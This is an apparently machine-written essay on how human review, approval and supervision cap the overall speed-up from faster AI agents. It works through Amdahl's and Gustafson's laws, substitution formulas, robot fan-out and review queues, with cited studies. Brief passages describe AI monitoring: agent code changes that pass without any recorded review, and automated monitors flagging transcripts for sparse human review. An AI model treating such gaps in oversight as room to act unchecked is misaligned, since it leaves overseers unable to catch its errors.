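# Human oversight as a limit on the speed-up from faster AI

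## The question and the terms it needs

Human oversight of an AI system is the work people do to direct it, check its output and step in when it goes wrong. That work takes time, and a faster computer does not shorten it. As AI systems write more software, run more experiments and make more administrative decisions, waiting for people can come to account for most of the time a job takes. If people keep this role, how much of an AI system's gain in speed carries over to the whole job?

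Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs by itself) to fix a small bug in how a firm's website handles dates. The agent writes the fix in 30 minutes. A colleague has to approve it before it goes into the firm's code but doesn't get to it until the next day, so the accepted fix arrives 24 hours after the request.

The 30 minutes are the *machine step*, the part of a job that a computer or AI system does and that faster computation shortens. The other 23 and a half hours are the *human step*, the part that waits on a person to set direction, review, approve or correct. The colleague may spend only ten minutes of that time reading the fix and the rest on meetings, other tasks and sleep, but all of it counts because the job can't continue until the colleague is done.

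The *human share* is the fraction of the job's original time that the human step takes, here 23.5 ÷ 24, or about 98 per cent. Suppose the agent becomes ten times faster and writes the fix in 3 minutes. The job then takes 23 hours and 33 minutes, a saving of 27 minutes. Its *speed-up*, the old completion time divided by the new one, is 1.019. With a *proportional speed-up*, in which the whole job gets faster by the same factor as the machine step, the job would take 2 hours and 24 minutes. If the agent needed no time at all, the saving would reach its maximum of 30 minutes and the speed-up would reach its *ceiling* of 24 ÷ 23.5, or 1.021. Computer architects call the general rule Amdahl's law.

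*Latency* is the time from the start of a job to its accepted result, and *throughput* is the number of results the firm accepts per unit of time. If the agents leave ten fixes overnight and the colleague approves them all each morning, latency is about a day and throughput is ten a day. If the agents leave twenty and the colleague still approves them all, throughput doubles but latency is still about a day.

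A day is a realistic wait for review, but waits vary widely. Google's engineering guidance, *Speed of Code Reviews*, sets one business day as the longest a reviewer should take to respond to a request. That limit applies to each response, and a change may need several rounds. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by five coding agents on GitHub. Among those that people or their tools had decided, the median time to a decision was under 1 hour for OpenAI's Codex, 9 hours for Devin and 13 hours for Copilot. The means were far longer, about 19 hours for Codex and more than 80 for the other two, so a minority of changes waited for days. These figures exclude the roughly 7 per cent of requests that were still open.

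Some waits are short because nobody reviewed the change. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which has the same number of agent-written requests and appears to draw on the same data, 61 per cent of those requests had no recorded review and only about 16 per cent showed any human participation. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a record, so the true figure for oversight is probably higher. Timestamps look much the same whether a review was quick or never happened, which makes merge times hard to interpret. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), agent-written changes in public projects had a lower median time to merge than human-written ones in every month observed. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found turnaround ten times shorter for Codex and left open whether the changes had received real scrutiny.

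### Faster, more numerous, better

People use "faster AI" loosely for several kinds of improvement, which have different effects once a person is part of the job. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of mind: one that does what a human does but faster, a collection of many smaller minds, and one that can do intellectual work beyond human reach. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* compare these to a baker baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better ones. In another example from the notes, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel find it only slightly sooner than one would.

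In the date-fixing job, an agent that works ten times faster finishes in 3 minutes. Ten agents at the old speed still take 30 minutes, but they produce ten fixes for the colleague to read. A better agent might produce a fix that needs no correction, or one so clear that the colleague approves it in a minute. Better thinking can therefore shorten the human step, which faster thinking alone cannot do.

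Forecasts often multiply the number of AI copies by their speed. For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought asked five AI researchers to imagine that 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, had replaced each employee of an AI company, and counted this as a 900-fold increase in cognitive labour. That is correct as a count of hours of thought, but the two factors have different effects when a human must review the work. Thirty copies can produce thirty times as much to read, whereas thinking thirty times faster makes a one-day wait for review equivalent to a month of thinking time.

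Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* treats serial time (time for steps that have to follow one another), the number of workers, and their quality as separate factors. Its imaginary "AutomatedCorp" has 50 times the serial time and 50 times the workforce of an ordinary AI company, and only world-class researchers. The question of human oversight as a limit is mainly about serial time. The number of workers also matters because more copies produce more work to review, and quality matters because better work may need less review.

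### Directing, checking and stopping

People can delay a machine's work at the start, when they set direction (decide what it should do), and at the end, when they check results (decide whether what it did is acceptable). *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model of people working with AI agents to separate the effort each takes. The model treats a task as a string of *E* small decisions. The agent can guess many of them from what it has learned, but a person has to specify the fraction *ν* (the task's "novelty") that it can't guess, which takes effort of about *ν* × *E*. Checking takes at least *c* × *E*, where *c* is the effort per decision and depends on how much the person trusts the agent.

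Automatic tests can push *c* down towards zero, but they don't change *ν*, because checking whether an answer is right doesn't supply the right answer. For example, a test can confirm that the website handles 29 February, but somebody still had to decide that customers should see dates in their own time zone.

The two roles also differ in when they are needed. One instruction can cover a long stretch of machine work, while the need for checks grows with the output. Machines are also taking over the two roles at different rates. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes Claude as matching or beating skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but as still having large gaps in its judgement about which goals to choose.

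The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) defines oversight of a running system as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Quite different arrangements fit this definition, and they take very different amounts of time.

The strictest form of oversight is *approval of each action*, in which nothing proceeds until a person agrees. Every job therefore has to wait for a person. Policy documents call this a "human in the loop". The Spanish government portal datos.gob.es (2026) describes it as the AI suggesting and a person validating or correcting before anything happens. The European Union's expert group on AI, whose definitions appear in *Human Agency and Oversight*, defines it as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, and says that in many cases this is neither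 possible nor desirable.

Under *sampled review* a person checks only some of the output. The colleague might read one fix in twenty, after it has gone live, and the other nineteen then have no human step. The European Union's document points out that harm may already have happened by the time a reviewer finds an error, and that errors in unsampled cases may stay hidden, which is worst when the system does badly for a particular group of people. It recommends checking a larger share where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

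Under *supervision with power to stop*, the machine proceeds unless a person intervenes. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) gives the usual name, "human on the loop", for supervisors who step in only when necessary. This doesn't slow a job that goes well, but stopping a bad one in time depends on somebody noticing the problem, and a faster agent does more before they notice. A supervisor who needs half an hour to spot a bad pattern lets one change through if the agent produces one every 30 minutes, and ten if it produces one every 3 minutes.

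### Three answers

One answer is that the human step soon limits the speed-up. Liang calls the part of a task that needs human judgement "an irreducible serial component". In Liang's account, better agents reduce the human effort per unit of work, but a task twice as large still takes roughly twice the human effort. Boonstra (2026), in *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?*, reports from Google Cloud that the bottleneck in shipping software has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Anthropic has found the same bottleneck in its own code review.

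Others accept the arithmetic but think the cap is loose, because the job changes when the machine gets faster. An organisation can take on more work, rearrange it so that people look at less of it, or have a machine do part of the checking. Anthropic describes staff using Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, and an automated reviewer that reads every proposed code change before it can be merged.

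On the remaining view, the cap lasts only as long as people remain involved in the work. In the most far-reaching future that Anthropic sketches, AI systems build their own successors, and the pace depends on the available computing power or on how quickly the systems find efficiencies. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that fully automating AI research would make algorithmic progress about 20 times faster. This is well below the 50-fold speed they assume for each researcher, in an example where total computing power stays fixed.

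These views partly concern different quantities. The first applies best to the latency of a fixed job, the second to throughput, and the third to a job that no longer has a human step. A firm could easily ship far more fixes a month while a single fix still waits overnight. The views do disagree about what happens to human effort per unit of work as machines improve.

Liang's model predicts that human effort stays proportional to the size of the task until the agent can handle the whole of it, then falls to a small constant, with no intermediate stage. Liang also calls this the prediction most likely to be wrong. An agent that learned during a task could need less and less direction, so that the effort of specifying the task grew only with the logarithm of its size. Effort could also grow more slowly than the task if one high-level instruction settled many smaller decisions. Some software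 developers already have more changes to review than they can handle. *The final bottleneck*, a programmer's essay of February 2026, describes two options for their projects: limit submissions, for instance by automatically closing those from anyone not yet trusted, or have machines do the reviewing as well.

### What the evidence can show

Liang calls the proportionality between human effort and task size "essentially bookkeeping", because the model assumes that a constant fraction of decisions needs a person. In the simulations, human effort grows as task size to a power between 0.999 and 1.004. This confirms the algebra but doesn't show how human effort grows in real offices. A model of this kind can help identify which quantity is worth measuring.

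We know the outcomes of past cases in which machine steps became many times faster and people then decided what to do with the time saved. But older computers could do little of the reviewing themselves, so these cases are a better guide to the first two answers than to the third.

Researchers can isolate AI's effect on completion times in an experiment by randomly assigning people to work with or without it. But the tasks in these experiments tend to be short, and the tools soon become outdated. Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that, without experiments that vary the labour, anyone could become confident that faster labour would add little to AI research. No company can hire people who think 50 times faster to test this.

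Workplace records show that the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. Anthropic also sells the AI tool its engineers used, and it had no comparison group working without it.

Forecasts of when machines will do every task of an AI researcher are informed judgements, and they range from years to centuries away. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, for which the research institute Epoch AI interviewed eight researchers, cites this range as background. Because the forecasts differ so much, the reasons people give for them are more useful than the dates.

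## Amdahl's law applied to a human step

Amdahl's law began as an argument about computers. Amdahl (1967), a computer architect at IBM, disputed the claim by some engineers that single computers had reached their limits and that only many connected processors could bring large advances. He reported that about 40 per cent of the instructions in ordinary production runs went on "data management housekeeping", a fraction that had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping appeared to be sequential, with each instruction having to wait for the one before it, so extra processors couldn't share the work.

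Amdahl thought a machine built for a single purpose might halve housekeeping's 40 per cent share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. If housekeeping takes a fifth of the time and nothing shortens it, the run can get at most five times faster. Amdahl put the limit at five to seven times the sequential rate and concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much.

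Amdahl made this case in a debate with Daniel Slotnick over the ILLIAC IV, a parallel computer with 64 processors. According to a tribute in HPCwire (2015), Amdahl expected the machine's operating system to take 25 to 45 per cent of the processors' time, so he predicted a gain of only two to four times. The printed paper has no equations, but Amdahl showed the formula on slides. The name "Amdahl's law" dates from a report Willis Ware wrote for the research institute RAND three years later. Amdahl (2013) returned to the original formula in an autobiographical article.

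In his 1967 paper, Amdahl noted that engineers had overcome every earlier bottleneck in sequential computers, although it was hard to foresee how they would overcome the next. It may also be possible to shorten a human step. Amdahl's formula shows how much a slow step of a given length limits the overall speed-up, but it doesn't show that the step has to stay that long.

### The formula and a 40-hour job

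When the argument is applied to oversight, the human step takes the place of the sequential instructions. Liang's model has this structure, with AI agents as the processors and the novelty fraction *ν* as the share of the work they can't speed up.

Suppose an agent rewrites a firm's billing program in 36 hours, and an engineer then reviews the result in 4. (These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) The job takes 40 hours, so the machine's share of the time, *p*, is 0.9 and the human share, 1 − *p*, is 0.1.

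Now let the agent become *s* times faster. As fractions of the original 40 hours, the machine step shrinks from *p* to *p*/*s* and the human step stays at 1 − *p*. The new total is (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*, and the speed-up *S* is the old total, 1, divided by the new one:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With an agent ten times faster, the machine step takes 3.6 hours and the job 7.6, a speed-up of 5.3. With an agent a hundred times faster, the machine step takes 22 minutes and the job about 4 hours 22 minutes, a speed-up of 9.2. The second tenfold improvement in the agent therefore makes the job only another 1.7 times faster. An agent that needed no time would still leave the 4 hours of review, so the speed-up cannot exceed 10.

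The elasticity of *S* with respect to *s* measures exactly how far the gain is from proportional at any point. It is the percentage by which the job speeds up when the machine step gets one per cent faster, and a value of 1 would mean a fully proportional gain. Making the machine step one per cent faster takes about one per cent off the time it currently needs, so the effect on the whole job depends on how much of the current total that is:

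elasticity = (p/s) / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The agent's share of the total time is 36 ÷ 40, or 0.9, in the original job. When the agent is 10 times faster (*s* = 10), its share falls to 3.6 ÷ 7.6, or 0.47, and a further 10 per cent increase in its speed makes the job about 4.5 per cent faster. At *s* = 100 its share is 0.08, and the same increase makes the job less than 1 per cent faster.

As the machine step gets faster, the human step takes up a larger share of the total time. If the engineer had halved the review to 2 hours at the start, the job would have gone from 40 hours to 38, which hardly anyone would notice. With the agent a hundred times faster, the same 2 hours are nearly half of the total, and saving them raises the speed-up from 9.2 to 17. A firm that was right to ignore its review times when machines were slow can therefore be wrong to ignore them later, even though the reviews have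 not changed.

The formula assumes that one step follows the other. If the engineer could read the first half of the program while the agent wrote the second, the steps would overlap and the job could finish sooner. The formula also assumes that the job has a fixed size, whereas Gustafson's law, a later rule, applies to jobs that grow with the machine's computing power.

### Effort, waiting and check-ins

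So far the engineer has been sitting ready when the agent finishes. A busier engineer adds a wait, and an engineer who looks at the work several times may add several. The length of the human step then depends on the effort each review takes, the wait before it, and the number of check-ins:

human step = number of check-ins × (review effort + wait)

Suppose the engineer checks the program after each quarter of it. Each check takes 4 hours, a 3-hour wait followed by 1 hour of review, and the agent can't continue in the meantime. The four checks take 16 hours, and the whole job takes 52 hours. With an agent ten times faster, the job takes 19.6 hours, a speed-up of 2.7. The engineer spends 4 hours reviewing, as in the 40-hour job, but the waits lower the limit on the speed-up from 10 to 3.25.

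With a single check-in at the end, made up of a 3-hour wait and 4 hours of review, the faster agent finishes the job in 10.6 hours, 4.9 times as fast as the original 52. Some of this gain doesn't depend on the agent's speed, since the new arrangement would save 9 hours of waiting with the old agent too. But those 9 hours are 17 per cent of the old agent's 52-hour job, compared with 46 per cent of the 19.6 hours the faster agent would take under the original arrangement.

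If the firm keeps all four check-ins, a tool that lets the engineer read twice as fast saves 2 hours and raises the speed-up from 2.7 to 3.0. Freeing up the engineer's schedule enough for them to respond twice as promptly saves 6 hours and raises the speed-up to 3.8.

The example so far has ignored that check-ins also catch mistakes before the agent builds on them. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as an ordered series of steps that a firm can give to people or to AI. Consecutive AI steps form a "chain", and a person verifies only the output of the last one, so a longer chain needs no more verification than a short one. The only drawback of adding a step to the chain is a lower chance that the whole chain succeeds, whereas giving that step to a person breaks the chain and creates another checkpoint. A firm may therefore do best to give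 AI a step that a person would do better, because this avoids the extra checkpoint.

Suppose the agent in the billing job gets each quarter of the program right nine times in ten, the engineer always notices a mistake, and the agent then redoes everything since the last check-in, with the same wait and review afterwards. With the old agent, an accepted program takes 58 hours on average with four check-ins and 66 with one, because a mistake found at the end wastes 36 hours of work. With an agent ten times faster, the averages are 22 hours with four check-ins and 16 with one, because redoing the work takes a tenth as long but each wait for the engineer is as long as before.

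So faster machines give firms a reason to check less often, even if they trust the machines no more than before. But if the agent gets each quarter of the work right only 80% of the time, four check-ins are again slightly quicker than one, even at the higher speed (24.5 hours against 25.9). The calculation also assumes that the engineer always notices a mistake. This favours the single check-in, because the mistake could then be anywhere in a finished program.

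People can also put in more effort at the start. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes an agent that designed a chip for running AI models in 80 hours. Human review was the major bottleneck, and the only remedy the agent's developers found was to have the human designers think through the main constraints beforehand. That thinking is also part of the human step, so it shortens the job only if it takes less time than it saves in later review and correction.

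### Whether machine work can replace human work

An agent that works a hundred times faster could use some of the time it saves to make the engineer's review easier, so the review may not need the full 4 hours assumed in the examples so far. For instance, the agent might run the old and new billing programs on ten years of invoices and show the engineer only the cases where the results differ.

Some of the human work may also have been unnecessary from the start. When the agent took 36 hours, a 4-hour review added little to the total, and nobody had much reason to ask whether 2 hours would have been enough.

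A formula that economists use for combining two inputs can express the objection:

Y = (0.1 + 0.9 s^r)^(1/r)

Here *Y* is weekly output relative to the original, and the weights 0.1 and 0.9 are the original human and machine shares. The higher *r* is, the more easily machine work can substitute for human work. At *r* = −1 the formula becomes 1 / (0.1 + 0.9/*s*), which is Amdahl's law. As *r* approaches 0, the formula approaches *s* to the power 0.9.

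| Value of *r* | Gain at *s* = 10 | Gain at *s* = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely negative (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 (Amdahl's formula) | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 6.8 | 28 | 100 |
| Near 0 | 7.9 | 63 | none |
| 1 (full substitution) | 9.1 | 90 | none |

Amdahl's formula and the no-substitution case both treat the review as indispensable, but the no-substitution case gives no gain because the engineer has no extra hours for reviewing. In the original 40-hour job, the engineer reviews for 4 hours in every 40. With the agent ten times faster and one job following another, the engineer reviews for 4 hours in every 7.6. Output rises 5.3 times because the engineer does 5.3 times as much reviewing each week. If other duties still allow only 4 hours of review in every 40, the firm can accept only one program every 40 hours, however fast the agent is.

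The size of the gain depends on *r*, which determines whether output has a ceiling. If *r* is negative, the human contribution eventually limits output, although the limit may be very high. If *r* is zero or above, output keeps growing as long as the machine gets faster. When the machine becomes ten times faster, the difference is modest, with a 5.3-fold gain under Amdahl's formula and a 7.9-fold gain with *r* near 0. When it becomes a hundred times faster, the second gain is nearly seven times the first, and at a thousand times faster it is about fifty times the first. Two people could therefore agree on everything they have seen of today's AI systems and still make very different predictions about much faster ones.

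The same problem arises in whole economies. Jones and Tonetti model the automation of the US economy and find that growth accelerates, but remarkably slowly, because of "weak links", tasks that remain slow and whose output other tasks can't easily replace.

### What would reveal the parameter

Records of how people spend their time would help most. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) considers a person who divides a working day sensibly between tasks that AI speeds up and tasks that it doesn't. The result is the formula above, with *r* equal to the elasticity of substitution minus one. Because this person can move time to wherever it is most useful, the gain is at least Amdahl's figure and at most a proportional gain.

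The value of *r* affects how the share of time spent on human work changes as the machine improves. In Cunningham's model, with the shares of the billing job, human work originally takes 10 per cent of the time. After a tenfold improvement in the machine, that share rises to 53 per cent if *r* is −1 and to 26 per cent if *r* is −0.5. It stays at 10 per cent if *r* is near 0, and falls to about 1 per cent if *r* is 1. An organisation that knew these shares before and after it adopted a faster system could use them to infer *r*.

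Measuring the share of time that tasks take only before or only after a speed-up can mislead. Cunningham gives the example of a fivefold speed-up on tasks that take 10 per cent of a person's time. If the tasks can't replace one another and the 10 per cent is the share before the speed-up, output rises by 9 per cent. If it is the share afterwards, output has risen by 40 per cent, because those tasks used to take much more of the day.

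A further difficulty is that people take on different work once some of it takes less time. Cunningham, of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gives the example of a literature review that takes 5 minutes with a chatbot and 8 hours without one. Someone who does one every day seems to fit 16 hours of work into 8. But if they would never have spent 8 hours on the review, the true gain is much smaller.

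METR (2026) calls work of this kind "Cadillac tasks" and gives an example in which two measures of the gain differ. An engineer spends 4 hours a day writing four documents and 4 hours writing four code changes. AI then halves the time per code change, and the engineer writes eight in the same 4 hours. The old day's work would now take 6 hours instead of 8, a gain of 33 per cent. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a gain of 50 per cent. For somebody who allocates time well, the increase in value lies between the two. If code changes become five times faster and the engineer still spends 4 hours a day on them, the bounds widen to 67 and 200 per cent.

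Kwa (2026), also of METR, applies the formula to Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before. Kwa assumes that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that other work got no faster. If the other work had to grow in fixed proportion to the code (*r* = −1), even instant coding would only let researchers double both, so an eightfold rise would be impossible. With *r* at −0.5, an eightfold rise would require researchers to produce 23 times as much code per hour of coding and spend only 17 per cent of their time on it. Kwa thinks the true speed-up is smaller and the share of time larger, and therefore that *r* is at least −0.5.

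This is a clever use of a crude number, but it depends on how useful the extra code is. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for this with Kwa's rough middle estimate would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4, which is still too much for *r* = −1. A large volume of code that nobody needed would weaken the inference more, since it would show that code had become easier to produce without showing that it replaced anything. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion. The split is between coding and all other research work, so a high *r* would not establish that machines can replace review in particular.

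Attempts to estimate *r* for AI research have mostly looked at a different slow input, computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a formula with *r* near 0. On its author's best guesses, staff who did everything four times faster would speed up AI progress by a factor of 1.75, and doubling the pace of progress would need staff about 5.3 times faster. Anthropic estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed, which its staff survey had put at about four times. Anthropic may have meant something else by productivity, but the gap between the estimates shows how much a forecast can depend on its model. The dispute over AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, also involves *r*.

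Existing data haven't settled the matter. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to produce one in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using records of four AI laboratories between 2014 and 2024, but the two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. Cunningham also doubts that a single constant value can describe very large time savings, and suggests adding small artificial delays to tasks to see which ones people give up.

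An organisation can also shorten its reviews without replacing what they did. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Anthropic's reporting that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. The human share of that work is therefore not fixed, but time records would look the same whether the monitors did the job as well as people or people had stopped looking. To tell these apart, a firm would have to randomly assign jobs to a full or reduced review and count the mistakes that got through. If the counts were the same, the hours cut from review would have been replaceable or unnecessary from the start.

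## When faster machines produce more work to review

The billing job stayed the same size however fast the agent became, but people with a faster machine usually give it more to do. Gustafson (1988) made this point against Amdahl in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, using results from a 1,024-processor computer at Sandia National Laboratories. Three engineering simulations (of stress in a beam, surface waves and an unstable fluid) ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times as fast as on a single processor. Gustafson put their serial part, the work that extra processors can't share, at 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. For serial parts of that size, Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 110 to 200 times.

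Gustafson's explanation was that Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed problem size, which is rare outside academic research. Engineers who get a more powerful machine use a finer grid or more time steps, until a run takes as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the work then grows with the machine, while loading the program and handling input and output take about as long as before.

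Let *s′* and *p′* be the serial and parallel shares of the running time on a machine with *N* processors. A single processor would need *s′* + *p′N* times as long to do the same work, which gives what is now known as Gustafson's law:

scaled speed-up = s′ + p′ × N

This doesn't contradict Amdahl, because the two formulas define the serial share differently. Gustafson's is a fraction of the time on the parallel machine, as *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* explains, whereas Amdahl's is a fraction of the time on one processor. A serial part that takes 0.4 per cent of a run on 1,024 processors would take about 0.0004 per cent of the same run on one processor. With that smaller share, Amdahl's formula also gives a speed-up of about 1,020.

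Suppose the agent in the billing job becomes ten times faster and the firm asks for a program ten times as large. The agent still works for 36 hours. If the review still takes 4 hours, the job takes 40 hours, compared with 364 with the old agent, a speed-up of 9.1 times. But if the engineer has ten times as much to read, the review takes 40 hours. The job then takes 76 hours, compared with 400 with the old agent, and the speed-up is 5.3 times, the same as Amdahl's formula gives. Making the job larger increases the speed-up, as Gustafson's law describes, only if human work grows more slowly than output.

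How much more slowly review time grows than the program makes a large difference. In the table below, the program's size grows in proportion to the agent's speed, and review time grows as that size to the power *k*.

| Growth of review time | Gain with an agent 10 times faster | 100 times faster | 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 0) | 9.1 | 90 | 900 |
| Square root of size (*k* = 0.5) | 7.7 | 48 | 222 |
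| Slightly slower than size (*k* = 0.9) | 5.8 | 13 | 19 |
| In proportion to size (*k* = 1) | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |

Only the gain in the last row has a ceiling. With *k* at 0.9 the gain can grow without limit, but an agent a thousand times faster speeds up the work only 19 times. All these gains also depend on the firm wanting the larger program. Sandia's engineers could always use a finer grid, but a firm may have no use for a billing system ten times the size.

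### Human effort in a larger task

Liang tries to model how human effort grows. The model includes the effort of specifying and checking a task's *E* decisions, plus the effort of correction and decomposition (breaking the task into pieces an agent can manage).

Liang models correction by assuming that the agent's small errors accumulate like steps in random directions. After *E* decisions, the work has typically drifted from what the person wanted by about *σ*√*E*, where *σ* is the size of a typical error. To keep the drift below a tolerance *δ*, the person has to step in about every *δ*²/*σ*² decisions. An agent whose errors are half as large can go four times as long between corrections, but with either agent, a task twice as long needs twice as many corrections. Liang assumes, without a separate argument, that decomposition also takes a constant amount of effort per decision.

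Success rates lead to the same conclusion. An agent that gets each decision right 99 per cent of the time has a 37 per cent chance of getting 100 in a row right. To keep the chance of success between check-ins at or above 80 per cent, a person would have to check every 22 decisions, or every 4 if the agent were right 95 per cent of the time. The formula implies that check-ins become rarer much faster as agents improve than the logarithmic rate Liang gives. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the interval between check-ins about ten times as long, and Liang suggests that each such cut takes roughly the same engineering effort. For any given agent, though, the number of check-ins stays proportional to task size.

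Proportional growth follows from the assumptions of Liang's simulations, so they are more useful for showing how much human effort each decision takes. In them, specifying a novel decision (one the agent can't guess) takes 1 unit of effort and correcting an error takes 2. When 30 per cent of decisions are novel, an ordinary agent requires 0.84 units of human effort per decision, and a more capable one requires 0.36.

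Most of this saving comes from correction, which falls from 0.49 units to 0.04 on the averages implied by Liang's settings. Checking falls from 0.05 to 0.02, while specification stays at 0.30, so the person with the better agent mostly gives instructions. In a separate simulation, Liang varies how much of a person's intent the agent can guess. Effort per decision is 1.05 units if the agent can guess none of it and 0.06 if it can guess 99 per cent. Human effort can therefore stay strictly proportional to task size and still fall more than seventeenfold as agents improve.

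Several of the model's assumptions could fail. For instance, if the agent is very fast, automatic tests may replace some of the specification as well as the checking. An agent that can produce thousands of candidates in very little time can use a test to select among them, so a person has to specify only the test.

Liang grants this for problems of pure optimisation, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. An instruction to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year is similar. It takes one sentence to give, and the result takes little time to check. But the owner might not accept an app that is legally doubtful or that collapses after six months. People often discover such preferences only when they see a proposal, and Liang expects more of these discoveries as the amount of work grows. This is plausible for a new product, but less so for a program that has to reproduce ten years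 of invoices, where most of the preferences are already on record.

The model also treats decisions as roughly independent. When one instruction settles many decisions, Liang thinks the exponent might fall slightly below 1. This would remove the ceiling but add little to the gain, as the row for *k* = 0.9 shows.

Learning during a task could help more. If the chance that a person has to specify a decision fell as 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of decisions already made, a task with 5,000 decisions would need about 9 specifications and one with 10,000 about 10. Liang wrote in March 2026 that no existing system learned this way, since agents could keep track of the current task but didn't update the underlying model as they worked. The work would also still need checking. In Liang's model, total effort grows more slowly than the task only if the effort spent on specification, checking, correction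 and decomposition each grows more slowly than the task.

A firm can also divide the work among more people, but then they have to coordinate. In Liang's model of a team, each member adds to the coordination the others have to do, and faster agents give each member more output to fit together with everyone else's. For a task of 5,000 decisions, the fastest team without AI has 100 people and takes 100 units of time. With agents that make each person ten times as productive, the fastest team has 18 people and takes 55 units, a speed-up of only 1.8. Even if the extra output needed no extra coordination, the speed-up would be √10, or about 3.2. Liang chose the coordination times for illustration, so the exact figures mean little. But the square root follows from the model's structure, in which the fastest team also gets smaller when the work per decision falls tenfold.

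### How many agents one person can run

Robotics researchers have studied how much machine work one person can keep going. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from two quantities: how long a robot can work usefully while its operator ignores it, and how much attention it needs before it can carry on. Together these give the *fan-out*, the number of robots one person can operate at once:

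fan-out = unattended time / attention time + 1

The same formula applies to coding agents. If an agent works for 30 minutes on a task and then needs 5 minutes of attention, six other agents can work while the operator attends to that one, so the operator can run seven. Each agent finishes a task every 35 minutes, and the seven together finish 12 tasks an hour.

If the agents worked twice as fast, each would work for 15 minutes between spells of attention and finish a task every 20 minutes instead of every 35. The operator could run only 4 of them, and together they would still finish 12 tasks an hour. Each task takes 5 minutes of the operator's time, so no increase in the agents' speed can raise that rate. The firm would still get each task done sooner and need fewer agents. If the agents instead worked at the old speed but needed half the attention, throughput would double, because the operator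 could run 13 agents and finish 24 tasks an hour.

Fan-out also equals the maximum speed-up under Amdahl's law. If the agent took no time, this job would take 5 minutes instead of 35, a speed-up of 7, which matches the fan-out at the original speed. An operator with one agent finishes 1.7 tasks an hour and can reach 12 either by adding six more agents or by making the one agent infinitely fast, but doing both still gives 12. Faster agents raise output as long as the operator has time to spare. With three agents, doubling their speed raises output from about 5 tasks an hour to 9.

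In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. Groups of eight people, each with 18 robots, raced one another for cash prizes, and the researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots in motion. The simplest robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. Tripling its speed cut fan-out from 2.54 to 0.89. The ground covered, roughly the number of moving robots multiplied by their speed, therefore rose by only about 5 per cent.

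Another type of robot could bounce off obstacles. Making these robots five times faster cut their fan-out from 4.44 to 1.62, but they covered about 1.8 times as much ground. The estimated attention per command fell by more than a quarter, probably because people had fewer robots to keep track of. So extra speed can raise output even when the operator is fully occupied, though here output rose much less than speed did.

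Better robots had a larger effect. Fan-out rose from 1.46 with the simplest robot to 5.11 with one that could plan a route around nearby obstacles. The estimated attention per command hardly changed, but the planning robot could make much more progress on each command. Fan-out also depended on the difficulty of the task, reaching 9.09 for the planning robot in a maze with fewer obstacles. Showing the maze on a smaller display, which forced people to scroll, raised the attention per command by 25 to 46 per cent.

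A high fan-out isn't always a good sign. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens the time its operator can ignore it. So if a firm's engineers each run ten agents, those agents may be very capable or very slow. Measuring the number of tasks finished per hour of human attention would show which. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of people running several coding agents at once, measures how fast they finish tasks separately from how many agents they run.

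The formula also tends to overstate how many agents a person can handle. The operator has to notice which agent needs help, remember what it was doing, decide what it should do next and put this into an instruction. Olsen and Goodrich think remembering the context is probably the main limit on fan-out. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) simulated the supervision of several drones and added the time each drone spends waiting for its operator to the formula. This cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67 per cent, mainly because of delays when operators lost track of the situation. The reduction was still 36 per cent in a highly automated system that needed the operator only in exceptional cases.

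### Review as a queue

The operator with seven agents never keeps an agent waiting, because every task takes exactly 30 minutes and every check exactly 5. When these times vary, several agents can finish together and some have to wait. Since a waiting agent starts nothing new, at most six can be waiting while the operator checks the seventh's work. But if agents start new tasks while their finished work waits for review, the backlog has no such limit.

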